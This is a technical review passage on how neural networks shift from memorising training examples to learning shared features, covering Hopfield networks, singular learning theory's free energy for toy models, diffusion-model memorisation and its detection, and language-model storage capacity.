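Apart from a constant factor, this is the Hebb rule with the D features in place of the P patterns. The usual capacity then applies to the features, so they are stable if D is below 0.138N. As D/N approaches 0.138, the number of patterns needed grows without limit.

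Each of the P training patterns contributes a share of 1/P to the average, so its contribution shrinks as P grows, while the part that comes from the features stays the same size. A finite training set also adds a chance error of about 1/√P to each coupling. With N = 2,000 and D = 60, the feature part of a coupling is typically about 0.08, while the chance error is about 0.10 for 100 patterns and 0.02 for 2,000.

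The particular sample of training patterns affects the couplings through this error. If two features happen to have coefficients of the same sign in most of the patterns, the couplings link them, even though the features are independent in the population.

### Patterns the network has never received

Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, built each pattern from L features, with coefficients of +1 or −1. They simulated networks with 32,000 neurons and increased the number of training patterns at a fixed D/N. The training patterns were stable at first, then became unstable. Once the features became stable, the training patterns became stable again, and so did new patterns made from the same features.

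Kalaj and colleagues conclude that the network stores each pattern separately when there are few patterns, but stores the features when there are many, and can then hold any mixture of a few features. A stable training pattern is therefore evidence of memorisation only if new patterns of the same kind are unstable.

Hopfield networks have stable mixtures of their stored patterns, which are usually unwanted. A mixture of three features agrees with each of them at three quarters of the neurons, so its overlap with each is 1/2. At a neuron where one feature disagrees with the other two, the sum holding the neuron in place is only 1/2, compared with 1 for a single stored feature. The weakest sum is 3/8 for a mixture of five features and about 0.8/√L for a larger odd number L. Mixtures of an even number are unstable. Interference from the other features, at about √(D/N), does not shrink in the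 same way as L grows. The mixture can therefore be stable only if L × D is small enough compared with N.

If the number of features mixed in each pattern, L, is fixed, the total number of features, D, can grow in proportion to the number of neurons, N. If each pattern mixes all the features, so that L = D, then D can grow only in proportion to √N, which is only about 180 for 32,000 neurons. Kalaj and colleagues derived both scalings from a similar comparison of signal and noise, and their simulations agreed. Mixtures of more features also need more training patterns before they become stable.

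### What the large-size limit says about a particular draw

In the limit that Negri and colleagues study, the network's phase depends only on P/N and D/N. Two random training sets with different patterns but the same ratios almost certainly put the network in the same phase. Differences between draws are finite-size effects, which shrink as the network grows.

The total squared overlap between one pattern and all the others roughly indicates how quickly the patterns fade. For independent patterns, its mean is about P/N and its standard deviation is √(2/P) times the mean. At the storage limit, the standard deviation is 8.5% of the mean for 2,000 neurons and 2.1% for 32,000. Near the limit, a small network may therefore retrieve a pattern from one training set but fail with another of the same size. The range of training-set sizes where this happens narrows as N grows.

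The published simulations fit this account but do not measure the differences. In simulations of pattern storage, Negri and colleagues averaged 25 samples with 2,000 neurons at each combination of ratios. The simulated limit was somewhat higher than the calculated one, and the gap shrank in larger networks.

The limit also leaves out how the draw of training examples could affect which few features the toy model learns, even if every large training set led to shared features. In the Hopfield network, every feature becomes stable at the same critical ratio, so features don't compete to be learned. The Hopfield network also isn't in superposition, since its features become stable only when there are far fewer of them than neurons.

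### Training the couplings instead of fixing them

The Hebb rule is fixed in advance, whereas the toy model adjusts its weights to reduce a loss. *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings* (D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient descent to set the couplings, training the network to predict each neuron's state from the states of all the others. Early in training the couplings resemble those given by the Hebb rule, but further training increases the capacity. With independent patterns, the trained networks could recover damaged patterns at P = 0.4N, almost three times the Hebb limit.

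For patterns made from three features each, training enlarged the regions where training patterns, features and new patterns are each stable. The phases therefore still occur in the same order after training, but the ratios at which they begin and end depend on the learning rule.

D'Amico and colleagues also trained a network on small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. With few training images, the network kept those images unchanged. With many, it altered training images and new images about equally, leaving both with an overlap of roughly 0.85 with their starting point. In a test on protein sequences, they used 20 training sets at each size but published only the averages, so this test doesn't show how results differ between draws either. None of these networks has hidden units, and they consider it unclear whether the change from storing examples to learning features would happen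 in the same way in networks that do.

The learning rule can also determine how much the chance features of a training set matter. Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks*, modified a rule that normally compensates for correlations between the training examples. Their version compensates for the correlations expected in the population instead. This reduced overfitting and let the network infer the underlying concepts from a limited number of examples.

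### Why the best polygon depends on the number of examples

Chen and colleagues, who proved that polygons are critical points, also calculated which polygon a Bayesian learner prefers. The learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and biases before it has any data. Here, each weight and bias has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner then raises the probability of settings that reconstruct the training examples well and lowers the probability of the others, which gives the posterior.

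To compare two polygons, one adds up the posterior probability of all settings close to each. The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy, which for large T is approximately

F ≈ T · L + λ log T + c

Here L is the polygon's loss, λ is its local learning coefficient, and c is a constant that Chen and colleagues estimate from the prior alone. A polygon with a lower free energy has a higher probability.

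Wang and Murfet chose training data using the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely the weights must be set. Near a solution, the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², w₂ has no effect and the settings form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. In simple cases like these, each direction in which the weights must be precise adds 1/2 to λ. With T examples, settings remain plausible if their loss is within about 1/T of the minimum. Their volume is proportional to T^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is the term λ log T.

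With two hidden units and six features, the model has 18 parameters, made up of twelve weights and six biases. Rotating a hexagon doesn't change its loss, so only 17 directions affect the loss. The learning coefficient λ is half that number, 8.5. A pentagon doesn't represent the sixth feature, so that feature's two weights and its bias can also vary as long as the output stays at zero. This leaves 14 directions and gives λ = 7. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that a simpler solution in this theory is one with a smaller learning coefficient, not fewer parameters.

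| Solution | Loss L | λ | Prior term c | F at T = 300 | F at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth output zero | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 | 64.2 | 120.7 |
| Pentagon, sixth output 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 3.63 | 70.6 | 124.1 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 | 69.3 | 113.3 |

The pentagon in the second row always outputs the sixth feature's average value, 1/12. This lowers its loss but requires three more precise directions, and this pentagon is never the most probable of the three solutions.

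The pentagon and the hexagon have equal free energy when

0.02055 · T = 1.5 log T + 2.75

which gives T = 601. Without the prior term, the answer would be about 445. The change is gradual. By this formula, the odds are about six to one in favour of the pentagon at T = 500 and six to one in favour of the hexagon at T = 700.

To check the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for ten training sets at each size. The most common solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The formula is an approximation for large T, and below about 400 examples the researchers could no longer classify the samples reliably. (There is also an inconsistency in the paper. Its printed probability model uses half the squared error, which would put the change near T = 1,300, so the sampling presumably used the full squared error, as the prediction does.)

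### How much a single training set can shift the odds

The prediction uses the average loss over all possible inputs, but the posterior depends on the loss over the actual training set. We can estimate how much this matters from the polygons' formulas, which give a difference in loss between the pentagon and the hexagon with a mean of 0.021 per example and a standard deviation of about 0.17. Most of this variation comes from whether, and how strongly, the example contains the feature that the pentagon leaves out.

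Over 600 examples, the total difference averages 12.3, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 between training sets. A shift of 4.2 changes the odds by a factor of about 65, so near 600 examples the random draw of examples can easily determine which polygon is more probable. With many more examples, the hexagon is more probable for almost every draw, because its average advantage grows in proportion to T and the variation only in proportion to √T. But the threshold for this small model stays near 600, so the differences between training sets near the threshold don't fade the way they do in a Hopfield network as it grows.

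The pentagon can leave out any of the six features, but this estimate assumes that it always leaves out the same one. Under the posterior, the feature most likely to be left out is the one that is weakest in the training set. At T = 600, a feature's total squared strength averages 33, with a standard deviation of about 4. If two features differ by 4, leaving out the weaker one is roughly 50 times as probable as leaving out the stronger. For a Bayesian learner, the theory therefore implies the conjecture that narrow models learn the features that happen to be strongest in the training set.

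Chen and colleagues did not report results for individual training sets. Their ten seeds changed both the training set and the path of the sampling method, so separating the two effects would require several sampling runs on each training set.

### What gradient descent did with the same model

Training with gradient descent produces one setting of the weights, which need not be the most probable one. Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature model on 1,000 examples, starting close to a square that represents four features. They also started 400 runs from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. In both experiments, the loss often stayed almost constant while the model was near one of the known critical points, then dropped as the model moved to another. Their estimate of λ rose with each drop. Training thus moved from simpler solutions with a high loss to more complex ones with a low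 loss, as the posterior does when T grows.

But Chen and colleagues never saw a model move from the pentagon to the hexagon during training, even though the posterior at T = 1,000 consisted mostly of hexagons and the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to one against the pentagon. They suggest that such a move may be very unlikely in any one training step, for example because the settings in between have a high loss. They therefore propose only that a change seen during training should have a counterpart in the posterior, but not necessarily the reverse. Their calculations support this for most of the changes they saw and are inconclusive for two.

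Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether differences in free energy predict how long such changes take. The hypothesis came from chemistry, where a reaction's speed depends on the energy barrier between two states. In 60 training runs of the toy model, the relationship was positive or negative depending on the method used to detect the changes, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. Lakkapragada measured only the difference in free energy between states and left estimating the barrier to future work.

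The Bayesian theory also does not yet cover the change from memorisation to generalisation. Squares, pentagons and hexagons all represent shared features, and with one active feature per input there are no combinations of features to store. With few examples, the learner represents fewer features instead of storing examples. The prior also makes storing examples unlikely. The exact circle for 30 orthogonal examples lowers the total squared error by 30, but its large weights and biases would raise the prior term by about 30,000. Gradient descent with weak weight decay penalises large weights far less, so it can store examples that this Bayesian learner would not.

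## A theorem on denoising autoencoders and its test on image generators

The theories above predict what a network learns mainly from the number of training examples. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the geometry of the training set, meaning which examples lie close together and which point away from one another. Under certain conditions, this geometry determines whether a network can settle on copies of its examples, on directions that many examples share, or on both. The researchers then used this idea to detect copied images in image generators' output.

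### From removing noise to generating images

A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy version of an example and learns to output the clean one. The network that Zhang and colleagues analyse is

f(y) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ᵀy)

Each hidden unit's column in W₁ determines how strongly the unit responds to the input y. The unit then adds its column in W₂ to the output, scaled by that response. The toy model applies the ReLU to its output, but this network applies it to the hidden units and has no biases. The training loss is the average squared error over noisy versions of the T examples, plus κ times the sum of all squared weights.

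Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion generate images by starting from pure noise and denoising repeatedly. Each step moves the image part of the way towards the denoiser's output. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe, a step that halves the noise level moves the image halfway to that output. If the denoiser turns every input into a training image, the generated image will be a training image.

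With a finite training set, the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss outputs a weighted average of the training examples. When the noise is weak, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest example, so the output is close to a copy of it. Trained image generators nevertheless produce mostly new images. Zeno, Ongie and colleagues (2023) offer one reason in *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?* When the noise is weak, the network trains only on inputs close to the examples, so the loss hardly constrains its output anywhere else. Their small networks returned the clean example for inputs within a limited distance of it, and interpolated almost linearly between examples.

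### Clusters at obtuse angles

Suppose the training set divides into clusters, and let x̄ₖ be the mean of cluster k. Zhang and colleagues call the set (α, β)-separable if

‖x − x̄ₖ‖ ≤ α‖x̄ₖ‖ for every example x in cluster k, and

cos(x̄ₖ, x̄ₗ) ≤ β for every pair of clusters k and l.

A small α means the clusters are tight. The theorem requires β to be negative, so the means must be more than 90° apart.

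Under this condition, each hidden unit can respond to only one cluster. A unit whose column points towards one cluster has a negative inner product with the examples in the others, so the ReLU sets its response to them to zero. If the noise is too weak to change which units respond, the network acts on each cluster as a separate linear autoencoder, whose best solution is known.

In that solution W₁ and W₂ are equal, and the columns for each cluster span its principal directions, along which its examples have the largest average squared strength. (Strength is measured from zero, not from the mean, so the leading direction is close to the mean itself.) If the average squared strength along a direction is v, the noise level is σ and the cluster has Tₖ examples, the network multiplies its input along that direction by

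(v − κT/Tₖ) / (v + σ²)

This solution leaves strong directions almost unchanged and shrinks those in which noise dominates. The theorem states that the training loss has a local minimum near this solution, and that the two are very close when the noise is weak compared with the gap between clusters.

The published proof has a gap when several units serve one cluster. It assumes that every direction in a cluster's principal subspace makes an obtuse angle with the other clusters' means. This is impossible, because the subspace also contains the opposite of each direction, which would make an acute angle. The argument still works if each cluster is a single example, or if the clusters are tight enough and the variation within each is perpendicular to all the means.

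### Isolated examples, full clusters and duplicates

If every pair of examples has a negative inner product, each example forms its own cluster. A network with at least T hidden units can then store a scaled copy of each example in the weights of one unit and leave the remaining units at zero. When the network receives a noisy version of a stored example, only that example's unit responds, which removes the noise in every direction except the example's own. With 1,000 inputs, the noise has a total squared length of about 1,000σ², but less than σ² of error remains.

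If examples far outnumber hidden units and each cluster contains many examples, the columns hold the clusters' leading principal directions instead. Zhang and colleagues assume here that each cluster comes from a normal distribution. As a cluster grows, its directions approach those of the distribution, and the part of the test error that depends on which examples were drawn falls in proportion to 1/Tₖ. Several units respond to each input, and the network can denoise new examples from the same clusters.

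The training set determines which of these descriptions applies. Two members of a tight cluster have a positive inner product, so they cannot count as two isolated examples. In this theory, the random draw therefore matters because it determines whether an example has close neighbours in the training set.

A mixed training set can lead to both results at once. Copies of one example form a cluster with a single direction, so the network stores that example while it learns the principal directions of the well-sampled clusters. Zhang and colleagues present this as an account of why image generators memorise duplicates. But an isolated example that appears only once meets the same condition. Copies make a difference through the weight penalty, because the formula gives a positive multiplier for an example x with R copies only if

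R > κT/‖x‖²

The number of copies needed grows in proportion to T, as in the toy model, but here the copies have to outweigh the penalty instead of displacing a feature.

### One duplicated point and one cluster

Take a network with three inputs and three hidden units, a noise level of σ = 0.2 and a negligible weight penalty. Ten of its 100 training examples are copies of (−5, 0, 0). The other 90 are all distinct. Their first input is 5, their second is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and their third between −0.2 and 0.2.

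The duplicated point needs one unit, with the column (−1.00, 0, 0), which leaves two units for the cluster. The cluster's average squared strengths along its three directions are 25, 0.33 and 0.013, so the network keeps the first two directions, with multipliers of 0.998 and 0.89, and drops the third. The columns (0.71, 0.67, 0) and (0.71, −0.67, 0) produce these multipliers, and both units respond to every example in the cluster.

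Now give the network two inputs that it has not seen:

| Input | Responses of the three units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0.5, 0.1) | 0, 3.87, 3.20 | (4.99, 0.45, 0) |
| (−5, 0.5, 0.1) | 5.00, 0, 0 | (−4.99, 0, 0) |

Both inputs have 0.5 as their second coordinate. The network keeps most of that value for the input near the cluster, because the training examples there varied in that direction. For the input near the duplicated point, it treats the 0.5 as noise and returns the stored example.

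With κ = 0.1, the network would reproduce the duplicated point at 96% of its strength. If the point appeared only once among the 100 examples, the network would reproduce it at 60%, and would not store it at all if κ were above 0.25.

### Five faces and ten thousand faces

Zhang and colleagues trained the two-layer network on celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. With five training images, the columns of W₁ looked like the five faces, and repeated denoising reproduced them. With 10,000, the columns showed patterns common to many faces, and the network generated new faces. Given a noisy face from outside the training set, the network trained on five images returned something like a training face, while the network trained on 10,000 preserved the new face's structure. Changing the random seed essentially only reordered the columns, and networks trained with three different optimisers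 all stored the individual images.

But the researchers chose the five faces because they were clearly separable, so the experiment does not show what would happen with five randomly drawn faces. The two networks also differed in more than the number of images. The one trained on five had a learning rate ten times as high and weight decay 100 times as strong, and the one trained on 10,000 received 80 times as many updates. Zhang and colleagues report that small changes to the settings hardly affect the outcome, but these differences are large.

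The theorem assumes separable data, so it does not cover the 10,000 faces. For a test that fits the theorem's assumptions better, the researchers drew 5,000 artificial examples from each of two clusters with opposite means in 1,000 dimensions and trained a network with 50 hidden units. The network learned about 25 directions for each cluster, and these agreed with the formula.

They also trained a network on a few overlapping images. It learned approximately a set of perpendicular directions that together span the images. Such a network can still represent only combinations of its training examples, but no single unit stores any of them. In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) calculated that, for a linear model of this kind in high dimensions, the cosine similarity between a generated sample and the nearest training example is about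 √(2 log T / T), where T is the number of training examples. This is 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.04 for 10,000.

### Detecting copied images

If a stored example activates one unit strongly and a new one activates many units moderately, uneven activity should indicate that an image is a copy of a training example. To test a generated image, Zhang and colleagues add a little noise (σ ≈ 0.17), run the image generator on it without a text prompt and record the activity of one intermediate layer. They take each channel's highest value anywhere in the image and measure unevenness as the standard deviation of these values across channels.

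The test used three models: Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model trained on part of the ImageNet photo collection, and a model trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. AUROC is the probability that a copied image scores higher than a new one. The last column gives results for an earlier method that also needs no prompt and examines how the denoiser's output changes around the image.

| Model | AUROC | Copies detected at 1% false alarms | Earlier method: AUROC, copies detected |
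|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.987 | 96.1% | 0.956, 91.5% |
| ImageNet model | 0.995 | 91.2% | 0.971, 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10 model | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.713, 1.3% |

On Stable Diffusion, the best method that uses the prompt did equally well (0.986 and 96.1%).

The test images were easier to classify than a generator's full output would be. For the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models, the researchers counted an image as copied if its similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5. They left out everything in between. The CIFAR-10 test had only 100 new images, so a 1% false-alarm rate means that one new image was wrongly flagged as copied.

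The scores support the theorem less than they seem to, because the standard deviation also depends on the overall strength of the activity. In the three-unit example, the standard deviation is 2.36 for the stored point and 1.69 for the new point in the cluster. If the stored point were (−3, 0, 0), it would be only 1.41, although a single unit would still respond. In a wide layer, the number of active units also has little effect. For the same total squared activity, the standard deviation is only about 1% lower when 25 of 1,000 units are equally active than when just one is active. The two-layer theory therefore does not explain why this measure separates the images so well in large networks. Zhang and colleagues found that other measures of unevenness worked similarly, including some that do not depend on overall strength.

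Another measurement tests the theory more directly. In both Stable Diffusion and the CIFAR-10 model, small changes to the input near a copied image changed the denoiser's output almost entirely along the direction of that image, as they would if the network had stored the image in one unit.

Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured the same standard deviation throughout the generation of CIFAR-10 images. They trained a small network to predict from the values so far whether the finished image would be a copy, and set the alarm threshold to allow 5% false alarms. The network detected 99.6% of copies, and on average it did so when the noise level had fallen from 80 to about 7.7. They also left out images of intermediate similarity.

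That is far more noise than the theorem's approximation is designed for. In the low-noise range, *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) reports that a trained image model memorised very little at noise levels below 0.3, even though the denoiser with the lowest training loss would memorise almost everything there. Zhang's detector reads the network within this range, so it can apparently recognise a copy at a noise level that contributes little to producing one.

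### Why a local minimum is not a prediction

The theorem shows that certain local minima exist, not that training finds them. Other solutions exist even when examples are isolated, because two units can share one example's column. Zhang and colleagues argue that Adam, a common optimiser, favours the solution with one unit per example, and their experiments support this. The theorem also does not compare the loss at these minima with the loss at others.

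*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) addresses the choice between solutions by comparing the training loss of a denoiser that has learned the true distribution with that of one that has stored M training examples. In that theory, it doesn't matter which M examples the denoiser stores, as long as they are selected independently of their content, so the theory cannot explain why a network stores one example and not another.

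Whether a diffusion model generates new images or copies its training images also depends on when training stops. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that models begin to generate good images after a training time that does not depend on the size of the training set, but begin to memorise after a time that grows in proportion to it.

The separability condition is also hard to meet with many clusters. The cosines between M means cannot all be below −1/(M − 1), and the proof requires α to be at most about a quarter of |β|. With ten clusters, the distance from each example to its cluster's mean would have to be at most about 3% of that mean's length.

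### One unit per example, or many examples in two units

The toy model's inputs never meet the condition, because they contain no negative numbers and so no two examples have a negative inner product. Subtracting the average example would help when all T examples are orthogonal, since it would make the cosine between any two exactly −1/(T − 1). But once T exceeded about 16, a typical pair that shares one feature would have a positive inner product even after the subtraction.

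When the examples are orthogonal and there is no noise, a network with one unit per example can still reproduce the training set. With noise, the units for the other examples each respond about half the time, and together they add roughly (T − 1)σ²/2 to the squared error. Biases can prevent this by setting a threshold. Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, solved a case of this kind. Their network has biases and a direct linear path from input to output, and one training example lies at the origin while the others are orthogonal. They looked for the solution with the smallest weights that returns each example exactly from any input close to it.

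The solution uses separate units for each example, so every sum of different training examples is also a stable point, where repeated denoising at a fixed low noise level can come to rest. In a trained network with 30 perpendicular examples, 429 of the 435 sums of two examples were stable, as were 3,390 of the 4,060 sums of three. A network can therefore store every training example and still generate points outside the training set.

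The toy model, which stores its examples in superposition, cannot produce arbitrary sums of them. Henighan and colleagues had rejected using one neuron per memorised text as "extremely inefficient" for a language model, and suggested superposition instead. Superposition saves hidden units but needs much larger weights. In Zhang's solution, each column of W₁ has length at most 1, so the total squared weight for 30 examples is at most 30, compared with about 1,370 for the exact circle.

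Large weights also make the circle sensitive to noise. If the examples have length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in every input, the response of a unit that stores one example varies by about 5%. On the circle for 30 examples, the same noise moves the hidden vector by about 1.3 in each dimension, while neighbouring examples are only 1.41 apart. Training on noisy inputs should therefore discourage storing examples on a circle, although none of these experiments tested this.

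*Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Ye et al., 2026) proves that a network implementing the denoiser with the lowest training loss has to grow with the number of training examples. This does not conflict with the two-unit model, because that model has to reproduce its examples only from clean inputs.

Superposition would also make uneven activity a less reliable sign of memorisation. An example stored on the circle at 45° to both axes activates the two hidden units equally, so a network can show balanced activity even when it has stored the example.

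## Signs of stored examples in larger trained networks

In the toy model, researchers know the features because they built the inputs from them. Nobody has a list of the features for a network trained on real images or text, but the training examples are still available. Chris Olah therefore suggested looking for directions that each correspond to a single training example. In a comment published with the work of Henighan and colleagues, he reported trying this on a network with one hidden layer of 512 units that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

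### A score for directions that serve one example

The toy model's example dimensionality measures overlap along the direction of the example's own hidden vector. In a larger network, even a memorised example probably activates some shared features, which would lower its score. Olah's version, the maximal data dimensionality, takes the highest value over all directions v in the hidden space:

D*(Xₖ) = max over v of (v · hₖ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

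A score of 1 means that along some direction, only example k has any activity.

Most digits had similar scores. A few scored almost 100 times the typical value, and these tended to look odd. Olah was tempted to think the network had memorised them, but called the evidence "far from conclusive".

The maximum has a simple formula. Let G = Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, so that the denominator is vᵀGv, and substitute u = G^(1/2)v. The ratio becomes (u · G^(−1/2)hₖ)² / ‖u‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most ‖G^(−1/2)hₖ‖², and it reaches that value when u points along G^(−1/2)hₖ. Therefore

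D*(Xₖ) = hₖᵀG⁻¹hₖ

If some hidden units never respond, G has no inverse, and one uses the pseudo-inverse, which ignores the unused directions.

Statisticians call this quantity leverage. If a linear regression predicts some target from the hidden activations, changing the target of example k by 1 changes the prediction for that example by its leverage. When the leverage is close to 1, the regression can fit this target almost regardless of the other examples' targets.

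The scores add up to the trace of G⁻¹G, which is the number of dimensions the hidden vectors span. This is normally the number of live units, those that respond to at least one example. With 512 live units and MNIST's usual 60,000 training images, the average score is about 0.0085. A digit with 100 times the average score has a leverage of 0.85, close to the maximum of 1.

Olah also noted that the score is closely related to the likelihood of each example under a normal distribution fitted to the activations. If the fitted distribution has mean zero, the log-likelihood of example k is a constant minus T/2 times its score. Examples with improbable hidden vectors therefore have high scores, whether or not the network has memorised anything.

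A high score can also come from a direction that the network does not use. If 99 examples have the hidden vector (1, 0) and one has (1, 0.01), the last example scores 1 because no other example varies along the second direction. Yet its difference from the others is tiny and may not affect the output.

If an example appears R times, each copy's score is at most 1/R, because the other copies are active along every direction it uses. In the toy model, though, repeated examples are the most likely to be stored.

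### The same scores in an untrained network

Marius Hobbhahn reproduced Olah's results on 50,000 MNIST images and tested the score in other settings. Networks that differed only in initialisation seed ranked the examples similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87. Weight decay had almost no effect, although one would expect it to reduce memorisation. Images the network still misclassified appeared across the whole range of scores, with slightly more at the high end. A network has not memorised the label of an image it gets wrong, so at least some high scores must have another cause.

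Hobbhahn also found that the scores barely changed during training. Even a network with random weights ranked the images much as the trained network did.

An untrained network has memorised nothing, so its high scores must come from the images. This weakens the case that high scores in trained networks show memorisation. A layer of random weights followed by a ReLU roughly preserves which images resemble one another, so an image unlike the rest is likely to get a hidden vector unlike the rest. Hobbhahn's results fit this explanation. Olah had rescaled every image to length 1, and when Hobbhahn left out that step, digits drawn with thick strokes got the highest scores. The agreement between initialisation seeds probably has the same cause, so it is not separate evidence that trained networks store the same examples.

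The network may still have memorised the unusual digits. Its output layer could do this using directions that the random weights already provide, and there are few similar images to help it classify these digits. But the score measures how easily a linear output layer could treat an example as a special case, not whether the trained network does so.

A control would help to show how much training on an image contributed to its score. One could train a second network without the image, pass the image through it, and calculate s = hᵀG⁻¹h, where h is the image's activation vector and G is computed from the activations of the remaining images. Adding the image to the table of activations without further training would give it a score of s/(1 + s). Only the amount by which the image's score in the original network exceeds this value can be attributed to training on it.

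Hobbhahn also applied the measure to the two-unit toy model. The scores were high and nearly equal for small training sets, and lower and more uneven for large ones. The average must fall as the training set grows, because the scores always add up to 2 as long as the hidden vectors span the plane, so only the change in their distribution is informative. When the toy model stores all T examples evenly, each scores 2/T. A few very high scores among thousands of ordinary ones therefore suggest that a network stores a few examples in separate directions, rather than many examples in superposition.

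### How much a language model can store

Researchers can also measure memorisation from a model's predictions, without looking at its hidden units. In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and co-authors define it by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text using that model. They count as memorised the bits that the trained model saves beyond those saved by a reference model, which captures the general patterns in the data.

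The researchers first trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount a model memorised grew with the training set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

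The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter in small transformers that learned random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier measurements of about 2 bits when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues saw a similar effect with their largest training set, which had 8 million strings that each appeared about 256 times. The total memorised stayed about 45% below the plateau.

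They then trained models on 64-token passages from web pages, after removing duplicates. The test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and fell rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. The fall began at roughly 100,000 passages. One theory they suggest is that when a model can no longer store examples separately, it has to share information between them, which leads it to generalise.

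The ability to reproduce a passage is a poor guide to memorisation in these models. With very small training sets, a model given the first 32 tokens of any training passage could complete it exactly. With large training sets, it could still complete some, but it completed unseen passages equally well. In some cases, the loss could be used to identify training passages with an F1 score of 0.97 (where 1 is perfect), even though the model could not complete any of them.

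### Capacity and the number of appearances

In the toy model, Jermyn's results fit the ten-appearances rule better than a similar explanation based on storage running out. A rough calculation shows how the two explanations might be compatible.

The toy model has n(m + 1) parameters. Recording which features are active in one example takes about n(1 − S) log₂(e/(1 − S)) bits, which is 114 bits in the original setting. (Recording their strengths would take more.) If the model could store c bits per parameter, it would run out of capacity when

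T(1 − S) = c(m + 1) / log₂(e/(1 − S))

The left side is the expected number of appearances per feature, and n has cancelled out. With c = 3.6 and two hidden units, the limit is 0.7 appearances for S = 0.9999, 0.95 for S = 0.999 and 1.3 for S = 0.99. A capacity limit therefore looks much like a fixed number of appearances when only the sparsity changes, so we cannot rule out a capacity limit from Jermyn's aligned curves alone.

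But the model cannot keep storing examples until features have appeared ten times. In the original setting, that would require 38 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold. The limit of 0.95 appearances corresponds to T ≈ 950, which is closer to where the polygon of examples broke up in the original experiment (T = 700) than to where the pentagon of features formed (T = 5,000). This agreement may be a coincidence, since c was measured in transformers.

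Perhaps a model learns shared features only when it can no longer store its examples and the features have appeared often enough to be worth learning. Common patterns in text appear thousands of times before a model reaches capacity, so capacity would determine when generalisation begins. In the toy model, each feature has appeared only about once by that point, so the number of appearances would determine it instead. This would also explain the disordered range between the polygon and the pentagon.

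Varying the number of hidden units, m, could test this idea. The capacity limit grows in proportion to m + 1, so increasing m from two to five should double the training-set size at which storage ends. It should not change the size at which the model starts to learn features, unless the wider model keeps storing examples after each feature has appeared ten times.

### Image generators trained on different images

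The closest counterpart to changing the data seed is training pairs of diffusion models on different images from the same collection. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2023) found in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* that two denoisers trained on sets with no image in common learned nearly the same function when the sets were large enough. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) repeated the comparison with 1 to 100,000 CelebA portraits. Models trained on one or ten images produced different outputs that resembled their own training images, while those trained on 10,000 to 100,000 produced outputs similar to each other's.

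The number of examples a model needs to avoid memorising them depends on when training stops. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained two models, each on a separate set of only 2,048 portraits, and had them generate images from the same noise throughout training. At first the two models produced nearly identical images. After a certain point the images diverged, and each model's became more like its own training set. The choice of examples therefore affected the output mainly late in training.

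They also trained models with about half a billion parameters on 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The training time before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of training images. By the end of training, copies made up 100% of the output for the smaller sets and 1% for the largest. For a language diffusion model trained on 64 to 1,024 short texts, the time before copying began was also roughly proportional to the number of texts.

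Bonnaire and colleagues also trained smaller models on 32 × 32 pixel greyscale portraits. These models produced good images after about 100,000 updates and began copying training images after about 300 updates for each image in the training set. By these figures, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images starts copying before it can generate good images.

The delay persisted when every update used the whole training set, so that all models had seen each of their images equally often. It therefore can't be explained by larger training sets giving a model fewer passes over each image. Favero and colleagues attribute the delay to narrow components of the denoising function, which they call scorelets, that each pull nearby inputs towards a single training image. They showed that in kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates some neural networks, the time needed to learn these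 components grows in proportion to the number of training images.

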